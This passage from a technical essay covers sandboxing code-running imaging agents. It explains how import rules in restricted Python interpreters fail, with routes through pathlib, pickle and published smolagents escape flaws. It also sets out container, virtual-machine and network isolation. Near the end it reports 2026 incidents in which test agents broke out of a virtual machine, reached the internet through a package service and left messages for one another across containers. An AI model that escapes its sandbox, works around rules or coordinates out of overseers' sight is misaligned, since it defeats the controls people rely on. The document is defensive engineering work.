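
These percentages come from small models trained for visual search, so they are a poor guide to how often GPT-4.1 ignored evidence on pathology questions. They show, however, that some of the behaviour in NOVA's review can occur without a refused import or an operation limit. Hou and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which rewards a model for the right answer or for using a tool at all, but hardly ever for using it well.

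### What a direct test would need

Vaidya and colleagues didn't run NOVA without its limits, so their results can't show how many points the limits took off its score. A direct test would keep the model, tools, instructions and questions the same and raise the operation limit from ten million to a hundred million, then remove it. The researchers could relax the rules safely by running the code on a disposable computer with copies of the slides. They would also need to count the images each answer covered, because the score alone isn't always enough to reveal an incomplete analysis.

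The import list should be tested separately from the operation limit. If the researchers relaxed both at once, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from extra computation or from a newly available library. Varying the error message while keeping the limit fixed would also help. The model may analyse fewer images if the message only reports too many operations, but write better code if the message identifies the slow loop and suggests a numpy calculation. If the better message removed most of the incomplete answers, the developers could keep the limit.

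Some of the results described earlier show that limits on code can worsen an agent's performance. On SlideQuest, GPT-4.1 without NOVA's tools scored much lower when it could run code only once instead of up to 20 times. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, the agents' programs for 2D images were less accurate when the rules prohibited neural networks, though those agents also had less time.

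Both of those limits take away something the task needs. Under the operation limit, numpy can still do the same calculation, so a capable model should lose less. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may choose numpy more often or recover better when a loop fails. NOVA's failure review covers only its default model, so it can't confirm this.

### Sandboxes that repair small errors

Developers can also reduce failures by having the sandbox fix minor mistakes. In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops, enlarges, rotates or brightens them, or does calculations. They found that small models, with around seven billion parameters, often wrote code that failed for trivial reasons, such as wrong indentation, an undefined variable, or a crop that extended past the edge of the image.

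Before running the model's code, Thyme's sandbox corrects the indentation, defines the path to the image and imports common packages such as cv2. It keeps variables from earlier rounds. To keep crops inside the image, it searches the syntax tree for groups of numbers whose variable name contains "box" or "coord" and adjusts them. If the model doesn't return its processed image, the sandbox looks for a new variable that seems to contain the file's path.

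The sandbox stops any code that runs for more than ten seconds and returns a timeout error. Before running any code, it scans for operations such as remove, unlink, move and rename, which could delete or misplace files. If it finds one, it skips the code and returns a warning to the model.

Zhang and colleagues designed these rules for quick edits to single images. Ten seconds is enough for a crop, but NOVA's rounds on whole-slide questions averaged more than six minutes. The scan for dangerous operations could also block harmless code. Medical imaging programs often clean up masks with skimage's `remove_small_objects`, which doesn't touch any files. If the scan matches the word "remove" anywhere in the code, it would block this function.

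Repairs can also hide real mistakes. Suppose the agent is working on a copy of a microscope image that has been reduced from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000. The tumour lies between columns 800 and 1,200 of the original, so the agent should crop columns 200 to 300 of the copy. If it uses the original numbers by mistake, a repair that trims the box to fit the copy gives it columns 800 to 1,000, a valid image of different tissue. Without the repair, an error would have warned the model that the coordinates were wrong.

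Whole-slide images make this kind of mistake likely because they store the same tissue at several magnifications. Variable names could also cause errors. In a CT program, a variable called "coord" might hold a position in millimetres, and fitting it to the image's width in pixels would change its meaning. A safer sandbox would correct indentation silently but report any change to a number, with the original and new values, so that the model could reject the change.

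Zhang and colleagues say that the repairs make much more of the model's code usable. However, their ablations vary the training and the rewards, not the sandbox, so it isn't clear how much the repairs add to the accuracy of the answers. The repairs would probably have done little for NOVA, because its interpreter already kept variables between rounds and the failures in its review came from code that ran too long or calculated the wrong thing, not from bad indentation.

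Thyme's training is also designed to avoid trivial errors. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Developers usually add randomness so that the model explores. Zhang and colleagues kept the randomness for the written reasoning but removed it for the code, because one wrong character in a variable name can make a whole program fail.

### Rewarding useful steps

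Hou and colleagues focused on whether the code produced anything relevant. Their model, CodeV, writes Python that runs in a restricted sandbox. The code can read the image but not change it, and has a small set of deterministic image and mathematical functions. The sandbox returns the program's printed output and any new images.

During training, a second model looks at each result and judges whether it helps to answer the question. It doesn't see CodeV's code or reasoning, because Hou and colleagues found in early experiments that judging those was unreliable and expensive. The total reward R combines the score for the answer with the average score for the steps that ran code:

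R = w₁ × answer score + w₂ × average step score

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts toward the reward. Suppose both are 0.5, and the model gives the right answer after three crops, two of which show the relevant object. Its reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. A model that guesses the right answer after three useless crops gets only 0.5. A reward based on the answer alone would be the same in both cases. With this training, CodeV used its crops properly much more often than the two earlier models, with no loss of accuracy.

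Hou and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on general models without teaching them to use code on images. Answers that involved code were correct less often than direct answers, and the models soon stopped writing code. A sandbox that rejects too much correct code during training could plausibly also make a model stop writing code, since the model would learn that code rarely helps.

A laboratory that uses a commercial model can't easily retrain it this way, but it can check intermediate results during a run. When the agent counts nuclei, for example, a second model could look at the outlines drawn over the image and judge whether they follow the nuclei. This check would help most with faulty tools and crude rules about dark nuclei. It would be less reliable for small errors, because the newer coding agents were bad at judging changes to their own masks.

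## What import rules can and cannot guarantee

NOVA's limits on code stopped some correct programs. In return, a laboratory would want guarantees, such as that the agent can't delete a scan. Import rules can guarantee this only if they block every way of deleting a file, and NOVA's rules leave several available.

### When blocking a module excludes an effect

The agent's code starts with the functions in the authorised modules, the tools and a few permitted built-in functions. It can also reach the functions that these call and the functions of any objects they return. The import rules exclude an effect only if nothing the code can reach, directly or indirectly, can produce it, whatever inputs the code supplies.

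Suppose a laboratory wants to make it impossible for the agent's code to delete a file:

| What the code may use | Can it delete a file? |
|---|---|
| math and os | Yes, through os |
| math | No |
| math and pathlib | Yes, through pathlib |
| math and a tool that clears out old results | Yes, in any folder the tool accepts |

Blocking os removes it from the modules that the agent's code may import, but the code may still reach os through another module. When the code deletes a file with pathlib, for example, pathlib calls a function in os, so the code doesn't need to import os itself.

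Showing that an effect is possible is much easier than ruling it out. Finding one way to delete a file shows that the code can do it, but ruling out deletion requires checking everything in R. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the interpreter enforces its rules without flaws.

### NOVA's open routes to files

NOVA authorises pathlib and shutil, which can both delete files. One shutil function deletes a folder and everything in it, according to Python's documentation. Hugging Face lists shutil among the dangerous modules that a later smolagents check blocks by default.

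The scientific libraries give agents more ways around import restrictions. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article from the security company NCC Group, tested agents that could import common data libraries but not os. These agents could often still read and write files on the computer. Two of the libraries, numpy and pandas, are on NOVA's list. Williams took the tested import list from Hugging Face's course on agents, which had more than 100,000 registered users and gave no warning about the list.

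These are some of the routes that NOVA leaves open:

| Effect | Route that stays open |
|---|---|
| Listing a folder | pathlib |
| Overwriting an image | PIL, cv2 or pathlib |
| Deleting a whole folder | shutil |
| Fetching a file from the internet | pandas, which accepts web addresses |
| Filling the disk | Any library that saves files |
| Running a shell command | pickle, if the code loads a hostile file |

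An agent can fill the disk by accident. Hugging Face gives the example of a loop that saves thousands of pictures with an authorised image library. In pathology, an agent might cut a slide into 50,000 tiles and save an uncompressed mask of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels for each. At one byte per pixel, the masks would take up 50 gigabytes. If each pass of the loop used ten operations, the program would use only 500,000 operations, well below the limit of ten million, so the limit wouldn't stop it.

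None of this put patients at risk in NOVA's tests. Vaidya and colleagues used public research data with the patients' identities removed, and they could have downloaded any lost slide again. Their software gave the agent a new working folder for each question, which helps keep results separate, but the import rules don't confine the code to that folder. A hospital that ran NOVA with the same 38 modules on its only copy of a scan would take a much larger risk.

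### Files that run code when loaded

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that can store almost any object, such as a trained classifier. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls. Python makes these calls as it loads the file, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the computer that opens it. Hugging Face advises developers to allow pickle only with environments they fully trust.

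NOVA allows pickle, and its import list doesn't apply to the instructions inside a pickle file. A hostile file could therefore use os despite the ban. It would have to reach the agent first, for instance in a dataset that a researcher had downloaded. A file that the agent saved earlier in the same task is safe to load if nobody has changed it.

Removing pickle from the list would help, but it wouldn't remove pickle from R. pandas has its own function for loading pickle files, and PyTorch, which NOVA authorises as torch, has traditionally used pickle to save trained networks. A laboratory could tell the agent to save small results as JSON and large arrays with h5py, both of which NOVA already authorises, but it would still need to control which files the other libraries open.

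Trained networks are a particular concern because laboratories often download them. PyTorch can load a file in a restricted mode that accepts only the network's numbers and a short list of approved object types, and since version 2.6 it does so by default. This mode works much like an import rule, but in versions before 2.6 a hostile file could still run code through a published security flaw (CVE-2025-32434). A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the numbers and a plain description of them, with no instructions to execute.

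The smolagents library has also had a pickle flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, describes unsafe loading of pickle data in the part of smolagents that runs code remotely. It rates the flaw 10 for severity, the maximum, and lists 1.23.0 as the last affected version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) dates the disclosure to December 2025. Current versions exchange data as JSON unless the developer turns pickle on. NOVA ran its code locally, so the flaw didn't affect it, but a laboratory that moved NOVA's code to a remote environment for safety would need a version later than 1.23.0.

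### Tools run with full rights

NOVA's tools run in ordinary Python, so each one adds whatever it can do to R. For example, the tool that outlines tissue in a folder of slides takes the path of an output folder and an option called overwrite. By default, overwrite is off and the tool skips any slide that already has results. If overwrite is on, the tool processes every valid slide in the input folder again and writes the new outlines under the same file names.

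Suppose a pathologist has spent a week correcting the tissue outlines of 80 slides by hand. To start over, an agent calls the tool with the same output folder and overwrite turned on. The original slides are intact, but the corrected outlines are lost. The agent's code imported nothing, and the tool worked as described. The developers could prevent this by removing the overwrite option or by having the tool create a new folder for each run.

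A tool also exposes any flaws in the software it uses. An example is MONAI, the medical imaging library that the coding agents used in the November 2026 segmentation study. In September 2025, its developers published three high-severity advisories about version 1.5.0 and earlier. In one (CVE-2025-58755), unpacking a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. In the other two (CVE-2025-58756 and CVE-2025-58757), loading a malicious network or data file could run code. The remedies are to check where each file in an archive will go, and to load only plain numbers from other people's files.

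Leaving MONAI off the list of allowed imports doesn't protect a laboratory from flaws in MONAI if the laboratory's tools call it. The laboratory therefore has to update the software its tools use as carefully as it updates the interpreter.

### Why nobody can check every route

A person could read the source code of json and math and get a good idea of what each function does. Such a review is practical for DrugClaw, the drug-question agent with four authorised modules. It is harder for NOVA, which authorises 38, including very large libraries such as scipy and torch that load many further modules.

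Modules also keep references to other modules. Hugging Face points out that even `random` contains a reference to `os`, which the smolagents interpreter blocks. To block such references in every library, the smolagents developers would have to know about all of them, and an update to any library can add more. A check of R is therefore valid only for the exact library versions checked.

Compiled code is harder to check. Much of numpy, cv2 and torch is C or C++ compiled to machine code for speed. Python can show that a compiled function exists and often what inputs it takes, but the interpreter has no Python syntax tree of the function's steps to examine. The function can open a file by calling the operating system directly, without using the os module.

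Compiled code can also have memory errors, in which a malformed file makes a program write data in the wrong place. In 2023, researchers found such an error (CVE-2023-4863) in libwebp, a library that decodes WebP pictures. It also affected Pillow, the image library that programs import as PIL, until version 10.0.1, which included a corrected copy of libwebp. Pathology slides rarely use WebP, but openslide and cv2 also rely on compiled code to read complicated image formats. An attacker could in principle use a flaw like this to take over a program through an image, even if all the program's imports were legitimate.

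Even with all the source code, no program can correctly decide for every function whether it ever deletes a file. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P that never deletes files and write a function that runs P and then deletes a file. This function deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so checking it would also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

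A checker can avoid the problem by refusing every function that it can't prove safe. This works well for a small language designed for one job, but it would probably block many of the numpy or torch functions that an imaging agent needs.

### Python's earlier attempts

Python once had its own modules for running untrusted code. The main one, rexec, let a developer specify which modules a program could import and replaced dangerous functions such as open with restricted versions. A companion module, Bastion, controlled access to an object's attributes. Python's developers disabled both in version 2.3, released in 2003, because of security holes they couldn't readily fix, and removed them in Python 3.

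Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox, which ran untrusted code in the ordinary Python interpreter and hid or blocked the dangerous parts. Stinner abandoned it in 2013 after about three years and called it broken by design. People kept finding ways out of the sandbox, and Stinner concluded that the interpreter had too much code to protect. The protections also blocked basic operations, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, which made ordinary programs hard to write. Stinner advised running the whole Python interpreter inside an external sandbox instead.

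PEP 578, a later proposal with a more modest aim, added audit hooks to Python 3.8. These are functions that Python calls when a program does something notable, such as importing a module or opening a file, and they can record the event or stop it. Steve Dower, who wrote the proposal, explained that this isn't a sandbox because Python needs many of its dangerous features for normal work and there are too many indirect ways to reach them. For instance, Python has to turn text into running code to import a module from its source file, so a developer can't simply remove that feature.

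Python's documentation warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass audit hooks that a developer adds from within Python. Compiled code in a library may not trigger the hooks. The hooks are still useful for an imaging agent because they can record which files a non-malicious program opened, including those opened through pathlib or PIL.

Both rexec and pysandbox ran untrusted code in the ordinary Python interpreter, whereas the smolagents interpreter evaluates each operation itself and can block it. But the values it handles, such as arrays and open images, are ordinary Python objects, with the same links to the rest of Python that defeated pysandbox. The design gives its developers a better place to put checks, but they still have to anticipate every dangerous link.

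### Published flaws in smolagents

The record so far suggests that they haven't managed to. The table lists four published flaws in the restricted interpreter.

| Flaw | Kind | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | Escape through authorised modules and functions | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | Escape through special attributes | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-2654 | Network requests to addresses an attacker chooses | None listed |
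| CVE-2026-4963 | Escape left open by the fix for CVE-2025-9959 | None listed |

CVE-2025-5120 is an example of the reachability problem, because the escape went through modules and functions that the rules allowed. Its severity score is 10 out of 10 in GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), 9.9 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), and 7.6 in OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025).

The difference between 9.9 and 7.6 comes from two of the eight judgements that make up a score. The score is 7.6 if an attack needs some action by a user and the damage stays within the component that has the flaw. It is 9.9 if an attack needs no user action and the damage spreads beyond that component. Whether the damage counts as spreading depends partly on what the interpreter is for. An escape crosses a security boundary if developers rely on the interpreter to separate untrusted code from the computer, but not if it is only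 a guard against mistakes.

OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) rates another sandbox escape 7.6 out of 10 for severity. The escape was possible because the interpreter didn't fully check the special attributes that connect Python objects to the language's internals. An attacker would need a prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful code.

Both flaws were fixed before they became public. PyPI's *recent updates for smolagents* dates version 1.17.0 to May 2025, two months before the first flaw became public, and version 1.21.0 to August, about four weeks before the second. Laboratories that installed updates promptly were therefore safe from both flaws by the time most attackers could have read about them.

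But the second fix was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) rates the remaining flaw at 6.3 and lists every version up to a development version of 1.25.0 as affected. NIST shows a score of 5.3 on a newer scale. In May 2026, GitLab still listed no fixed version. Vaidya and colleagues don't specify which version of smolagents NOVA used, but the newest was 1.23.0 when they released NOVA in November 2025, so whichever version they used had this flaw.

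CVE-2026-2654 is harder to classify. It is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send network requests on their behalf. On a hospital network, those requests might reach internal services that outsiders can't contact. According to *CVE-2026-2654*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the problem arises when a developer authorises `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, because the interpreter doesn't check which addresses the code contacts. Miggo calls this a design weakness, not a fault in a single line of code.

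The interpreter was following its rules. The developer had put requests in A, so everything requests can do was in R. Whether that counts as a flaw depends on what the developer expected, which may help explain the wide range of severity scores. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) gives it 6.3, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists 9.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) gives 6.3 on one scale and 2.1 on a newer one. None of the three lists a fixed version, but developers can avoid the problem by leaving requests off the list and supplying a tool that contacts only approved addresses.

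NOVA doesn't authorise the `requests` library, so it avoids the flaw as published. The same kind of risk remains because pandas can also fetch files from web addresses.

### A change in the documentation

Hugging Face has become more cautious in describing the interpreter. In the security tutorial for version 1.13, from April 2025, the company calls it "more secure" than ordinary Python but "certainly not watertight", and says that only isolation makes it safe to run code from a language model.

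Version 1.25.0 came out on 14 May 2026, according to Roucher's *smolagents 1.25.0* (2026), and its reference page still described the interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code". A developer who read only that page could reasonably have used the interpreter as a sandbox, although three of the four flaws in the table let code escape from it. In the page for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced those words with a warning that the interpreter isn't a security sandbox.

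The newer description is more accurate, and it also applies to the interpreter that NOVA used in 2025, because the interpreter did not become weaker between the two versions.

### What import rules do well

Import rules are still easy to set up, because the interpreter comes with smolagents and a developer only has to list the allowed modules. Hugging Face describes its stronger protections as more work to set up. With import rules, the agent can also call tools and keep large arrays in memory without sending them to another computer.

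Import rules also stop some accidents. Hugging Face reported in its 2025 tutorial that it had used the interpreter for many kinds of work and never seen it damage a computer. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the company didn't publish the number of runs or compare them with runs in ordinary Python, where damage may also have been rare.

An import list can also steer the model towards approved methods. When an import is refused, the model is likely to choose an approved library that the laboratory already uses. Analyses from different users then rely on the same few libraries, which makes the code easier to review. Williams recommends a stricter version, in which the list stays close to the safe defaults and developers write a limited tool for each type of access to files, databases or the internet.

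Refused imports can also serve as a warning. An agent counting nuclei doesn't need network connections, so if the log shows that it tried to import `socket`, somebody should find out why. The log is useful for this even when the import rule would be easy to get around.

A laboratory can tighten NOVA's import list with modest changes, such as removing pickle and shutil, and replacing pathlib with one tool that lists the input images and another that saves results in a single folder. The agent's code would then have fewer ways to delete a file by mistake. But it could still overwrite an image with PIL, cv2 or numpy, and an imaging agent can hardly work without such libraries. To protect the original scans completely, the laboratory has to make them read-only in the operating system.

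### Mistakes, planted instructions and workarounds

Import rules protect better against accidental harm than against deliberate harm. Suppose there are ten equally common ways for a program to delete a file by accident, and the rules block nine of them. Accidental deletions would fall by about 90%, but someone trying to delete files could still use the tenth.

Import rules are therefore most useful against mistakes, but only those that involve a blocked module. They would stop a model from running a careless shell command through os, but not from saving a rescaled image over the original, which is probably the more likely accident in an imaging laboratory. No published test has measured how many of an imaging agent's harmful mistakes its import rules would have caught.

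The rules are much weaker against instructions planted in data. NOVA's list of authorised libraries is public, so an attacker can study those libraries in advance and use any method of attack they still allow. The attacker may also know about flaws that the laboratory hasn't fixed. The same applies to hostile requests typed into an agent that is open to the public, which Hugging Face lists as a separate risk. Import rules make such attacks harder and may stop a crude one, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on them to protect patients' data.

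A model may work around an import rule to finish its task rather than to cause damage. Even so, switching from os to pathlib defeats the rule's purpose if the developers wanted to block all file access.

Better models are likely to make such workarounds more common, because they are better at using the libraries and try more alternatives when one approach fails. Developers can reduce the problem by telling the model what the rule is meant to prevent. For example, an instruction not to change anything outside the output folder covers pathlib, PIL and the tissue tool's overwrite option, which an instruction not to import os does not. The model still has to follow the instruction, but a model that is only trying to finish its task usually will if the instruction explains what the laboratory wants to protect.

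## What containers, virtual machines and network rules add

An import rule controls which modules the agent's code may load. The operating system can control what the code does, whichever module it uses. Suppose a hospital runs the agent's code in a container, where the code can read a folder of three scans but can't change it. The agent writes:

```python
import os
print(os.listdir("/scans"))
os.remove("/scans/scan_2.nii.gz")
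```

NOVA's interpreter would stop at the first line. In the container, the import succeeds and the second line prints the names of the three scans. The third line fails with the error "Read-only file system". The code would also fail if it used pathlib to delete the scan or an image library to overwrite it. The hospital's other scans aren't in the container, so the code can't list them.

### One check for every route

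A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to write to a disk or open a network connection. On Linux, Python's os, pathlib and shutil modules all delete files through the same few system calls, and so does the compiled code inside cv2 or torch. The kernel can therefore refuse a deletion even if nobody has checked the thousands of library functions that might attempt one.

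Running code in a separate environment also changes what smolagents' list of authorised imports does. In the local interpreter, the list sets which modules the agent may import. The remote executors use the same list to install extra packages in the separate environment, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The agent can import the os module there without authorisation because it comes with Python.

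NOVA's import rules do not apply to its tools, which run with all the rights of the user's account. A remote executor runs the tools as well as the agent's own code, so the container limits both. The executor also needs the packages that the tools depend on.

### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The simplest way to isolate the agent's code is to run it under its own user account, with no permission to change the scans. Any hospital server can provide such an account. But the code can still read every file that other users have made readable to everyone, see which programs are running, and use the network.

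A container gives the code its own view of the computer. A Linux feature called namespaces gives a group of processes a separate set of files, process numbers and network connections. Another feature, control groups, limits the memory and processor time the group can use.

The main weakness of a container is that it shares a kernel with the host computer. Code in a container may be able to take over the host by exploiting a kernel flaw that lets a program gain extra rights. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, an automated system found 948 such flaws in Linux in one run and generated a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Code in a container can't reach all of these flaws, because Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks a few dozen of Linux's 300 or more system calls by default, and a laboratory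 can block others.

gVisor, a program from Google, adds a second kernel between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, so flaws in the host's kernel are harder to reach. The drawback is that each system call takes longer. A program that opens 50,000 small image tiles may slow down noticeably, while a long numpy calculation hardly will.

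A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. If the agent's code takes over that kernel, it controls the simulated computer but still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. It might do so through a flaw in a virtual device, such as the simulated disk, network card or display. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few of these devices, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw.

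| Separation | What the code can use | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Everything open to that account | The host's kernel and the permissions on every file |
| Container | Its own files, processes and network connections | The host's kernel and the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | The same, with slower system calls | gVisor and the host system calls that it makes |
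| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the processor |
| MicroVM | The same, with fewer devices | A smaller hypervisor, fewer devices and the processor |

Developers can combine these. OpenAI, for example, ran its cybersecurity tests in containers inside virtual machines.

### Settings matter as much as the container

Putting code in a container doesn't by itself protect a scan. If the developer mounts the whole scan archive in the container with write permission, the code can delete it. By default, a Docker container also has no memory limit and can connect to the internet.

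A developer can make a host folder visible in a container by mounting it, which attaches it at a chosen place in the container's file system. A read-only mount lets the code open the files but not change, rename or delete them. This protects the original scans even if the agent's code runs as the container's administrator, as long as the code can't get out of the container or change the mount.

Resource limits cover the accidents that import rules miss. When a program exceeds its memory limit, the kernel stops it before it can slow down the rest of the computer. A time limit stops a program that spends hours inside a single library call. Disk space needs its own limit. In the earlier example of an agent that saves 50,000 masks of one megabyte each, a limit of 20 gigabytes on the results folder would stop the program after about 20,000 masks, leaving disk space for the hospital's other software.

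Network rules can allow full access, access only to a list of approved addresses, or no access. With no access, the agent's code can still import `socket` or pass a web address to pandas, but the connection fails. A list of approved addresses is more convenient than no access, but it relies on the filter that enforces it and on every approved server, because a server that forwards data elsewhere gives the code a way around the list.

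### A layout for a hospital imaging agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to measure liver tumours in 20 CT scans. The harness runs outside the container and communicates with the language model. It sends each piece of code into the container and reads the printed output, so the code needs no network connection. However, the harness may still send patient data to the model's provider.

The networks that outline tumours need a graphics processor (GPU), so they run on another computer. A small function in the container writes a request to the results folder, and the GPU computer reads the request and returns a mask.

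| Part of the layout | What the agent's code can do |
|---|---|
| Folder with the 20 scans | Read |
| Results folder, up to 20 gigabytes | Read and write |
| Folder of masks from the GPU computer | Read |
| Python and imaging libraries | Use the installed versions |
| Segmentation networks | Request a mask for one of the 20 scans |
| Network and passwords | No access |
| Memory and time | Up to 32 gigabytes, and 30 minutes for each piece of code |

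The agent can still do the whole analysis. If a mask contains 12,500 voxels and each voxel measures 0.8 by 0.8 by 2.5 mm, the code multiplies the count by the voxel volume of 1.6 mm³ to get 20,000 mm³, or 20 ml. The agent can use any installed library for this and save a table of volumes in the results folder.

If the agent tries to save a rescaled image over an original, it gets an error. If text planted in a scan's header leads the model to write code that uploads the scans, the upload fails because the code has no network connection. Switching from os to pathlib after an error doesn't avoid these limits, because they apply to both.

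The agent can still damage anything in the results folder, including its own earlier results. The harness should start each task with an empty folder and copy the finished results elsewhere. If a task needs a person's earlier work, such as the hand-corrected outlines on the 80 slides in the earlier example, the hospital can mount it read-only.

Several imaging systems already use parts of this layout. The containers in *The AI Neuroscientist* have read-only inputs and one writable folder, and *MuninAI* gives its code no network access. The Claude Code baseline in *LesionAgent* resembles the arrangement for GPUs. Claude Code ran in a sandbox whose working folder held copies of the scans, while the five 3D networks ran outside the sandbox and wrote their masks into that folder. The sandbox also hid the experts' annotations, so the agent couldn't look up the answers.

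Claude Code nearly matched LesionAgent's accuracy in assessing treatment response under these conditions, so it could still do useful work in isolation. The study didn't include a run of Claude Code without the sandbox, so it is unknown whether the isolation reduced its performance.

Copies protect the originals, but the agent can still change a copy by mistake and then measure the altered scan. A read-only mount protects the originals and prevents this mistake too. Copies of CT scans take little storage, though. A volume of 512 × 512 × 400 voxels takes about 210 megabytes at two bytes per voxel, so 20 scans take about 4 gigabytes.

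### The channel to the GPU computer

The program that reads the agent's requests runs on the GPU computer, outside the container, with that computer's permissions. A request that makes this program do something harmful causes damage outside the container, even if the container works perfectly. The stricter the rest of the layout, the more likely an attacker is to focus on this channel.

The format of the request matters first. If the agent's code sends a pickle file, loading it can run code on the GPU computer. JSON can hold only text, numbers, true or false, empty values, lists and labelled fields, so a JSON request contains nothing for the computer to execute:

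```json
{"tool": "segment", "scan": "scan_07", "point": [212, 188, 64]}
```

The program still has to check that the requested tool is on its list, that scan_07 is one of the 20 scans in this task, and that the point lies inside the volume. The request should identify the scan by a label, because a program that accepted any file path might open another patient's scan for the agent. The program should also write its masks to a folder that the agent can't change, which is why the layout has a separate one.

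The GPU computer doesn't need internet access either. A technical report by OpenAI describes how, in July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity tests reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. The company had designed the test environment to keep the agents' containers from contacting public package sites directly. Even after one agent took over the virtual machine around its container, the outbound network rules blocked it until it found a way through the package service.

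OpenAI had found and blocked a different flaw in the same service days earlier. Known flaws need fixing, but the service would have been safer with no route to the internet. Staff could, for instance, have copied approved packages to it. The agents also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they worked in separate containers. A hospital that serves several tasks from one GPU computer should therefore keep each task's requests and masks separate.

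### Why smolagents uses JSON

Harmful code can also leave a sandbox inside the results that a remote executor returns to the harness. The smolagents library supports Docker containers and three commercial services, E2B, Modal and Blaxel. The harness sends variables to the remote environment and receives results from it. If those results arrive as pickle data, loading them can run code on the laboratory's own computer.

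Hugging Face wrote in an older version of its security tutorial that running an agent's code remotely with E2B makes it impossible for the code to affect the local computer. The pickle flaw in smolagents' remote executors later showed that this claim was too strong.

The remote executors now exchange JSON by default and return an error if they can't convert an object safely. A developer can turn pickle back on, but a laboratory that uses a remote executor because it doesn't trust the agent's code has good reason to leave pickle off.

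JSON is less convenient for imaging. It cannot directly represent a trained classifier or an open slide, and it takes up a lot of space when it stores an image as a list of numbers. A mask of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, written as zeros and ones separated by commas, takes about 200 megabytes, compared with 100 megabytes at one byte per pixel and 12.5 megabytes at one bit per pixel. It is better to save the mask as a plain array in the results folder and send only its name, size and number type in JSON. The program that opens the array can then check that the file has the expected length.

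### What isolation costs

**GPU access.** Giving a container direct use of a GPU exposes the GPU's driver to the code inside, and the driver runs with the host kernel's privileges. The software that connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs has also had flaws that let code escape the container. NVIDIA fixed one from 2025 (CVE-2025-23266), rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in version 1.17.8 of its container toolkit. Running the neural networks outside the container avoids this exposure and needn't require much hardware. For example, LesionAgent's tools run on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

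An agent without a GPU can't easily train a neural network. The agents in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* had only a CPU, and their 3D networks fell well short of nnU-Net. A hospital that wants an agent to train networks could give it a virtual machine with a dedicated GPU.

A slide of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels holds 24 gigabytes of colour data before compression, and the compressed file may still take up a gigabyte or two. Copying 1,000 slides of 2 gigabytes each over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 4.4 hours. Mounting the slides read-only in a sandbox on the same computer avoids the copy. Commercial remote services can't do this because the slides have to leave the hospital.

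Memory can also be a problem. Hugging Face's default for a Blaxel sandbox is 4,096 megabytes, about a sixth of the size of that uncompressed slide. Code that loads the whole slide at full resolution would run out of memory, though code that reads it tile by tile would still work.

An agent without network access can't download a missing library, whereas the general coding agents in *BIABench* could download both packages and trained networks. A hospital that blocks access has to install everything the agent and its tools need in advance. For NOVA, that means its authorised libraries as well as Trident, LazySlide and HoVer-Net. If the agent then tries to import something else, it gets an error much like the one from a restricted interpreter, and the laboratory has to decide whether to add the package. An internal package service is more flexible, but it adds another channel out of the sandbox.

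Sandbox start-up adds little time to a long analysis. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines (microVMs), is designed to start one in at most 125 milliseconds, with about 5 megabytes of extra memory. According to Hugging Face, a hibernating Blaxel machine wakes in under 25 milliseconds. Neither figure comes from an imaging agent, and loading a large library such as torch can take several seconds more.

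Starting a new microVM for each of NOVA's 20 rounds would add only about 2.5 seconds to a whole-slide question that takes two hours. The bigger problem would be losing the variables from earlier rounds. It is simpler to keep one container or virtual machine running until the task ends, then delete it. Blaxel's machines also keep their memory while they hibernate.

The smolagents Docker executor communicates with the harness through a local network port. Disconnecting the container from every network would probably cut off the harness too, so the rules have to allow that one connection and block the rest. Details like this take time to set up, and mistakes in them are easy to miss.

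### Failures in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached real organisations' systems from test environments that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reported that a specialised OpenAI model had used flaws in the host's kernel and other software to defeat an ordinary virtual machine. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

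In Anthropic's tests, models reached the internet without having to break through any isolation. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, and both the company and its testing partner believed this. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident with the same cause. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as severe. This suggests such incidents were rare, although an earlier search had missed the fourth one.

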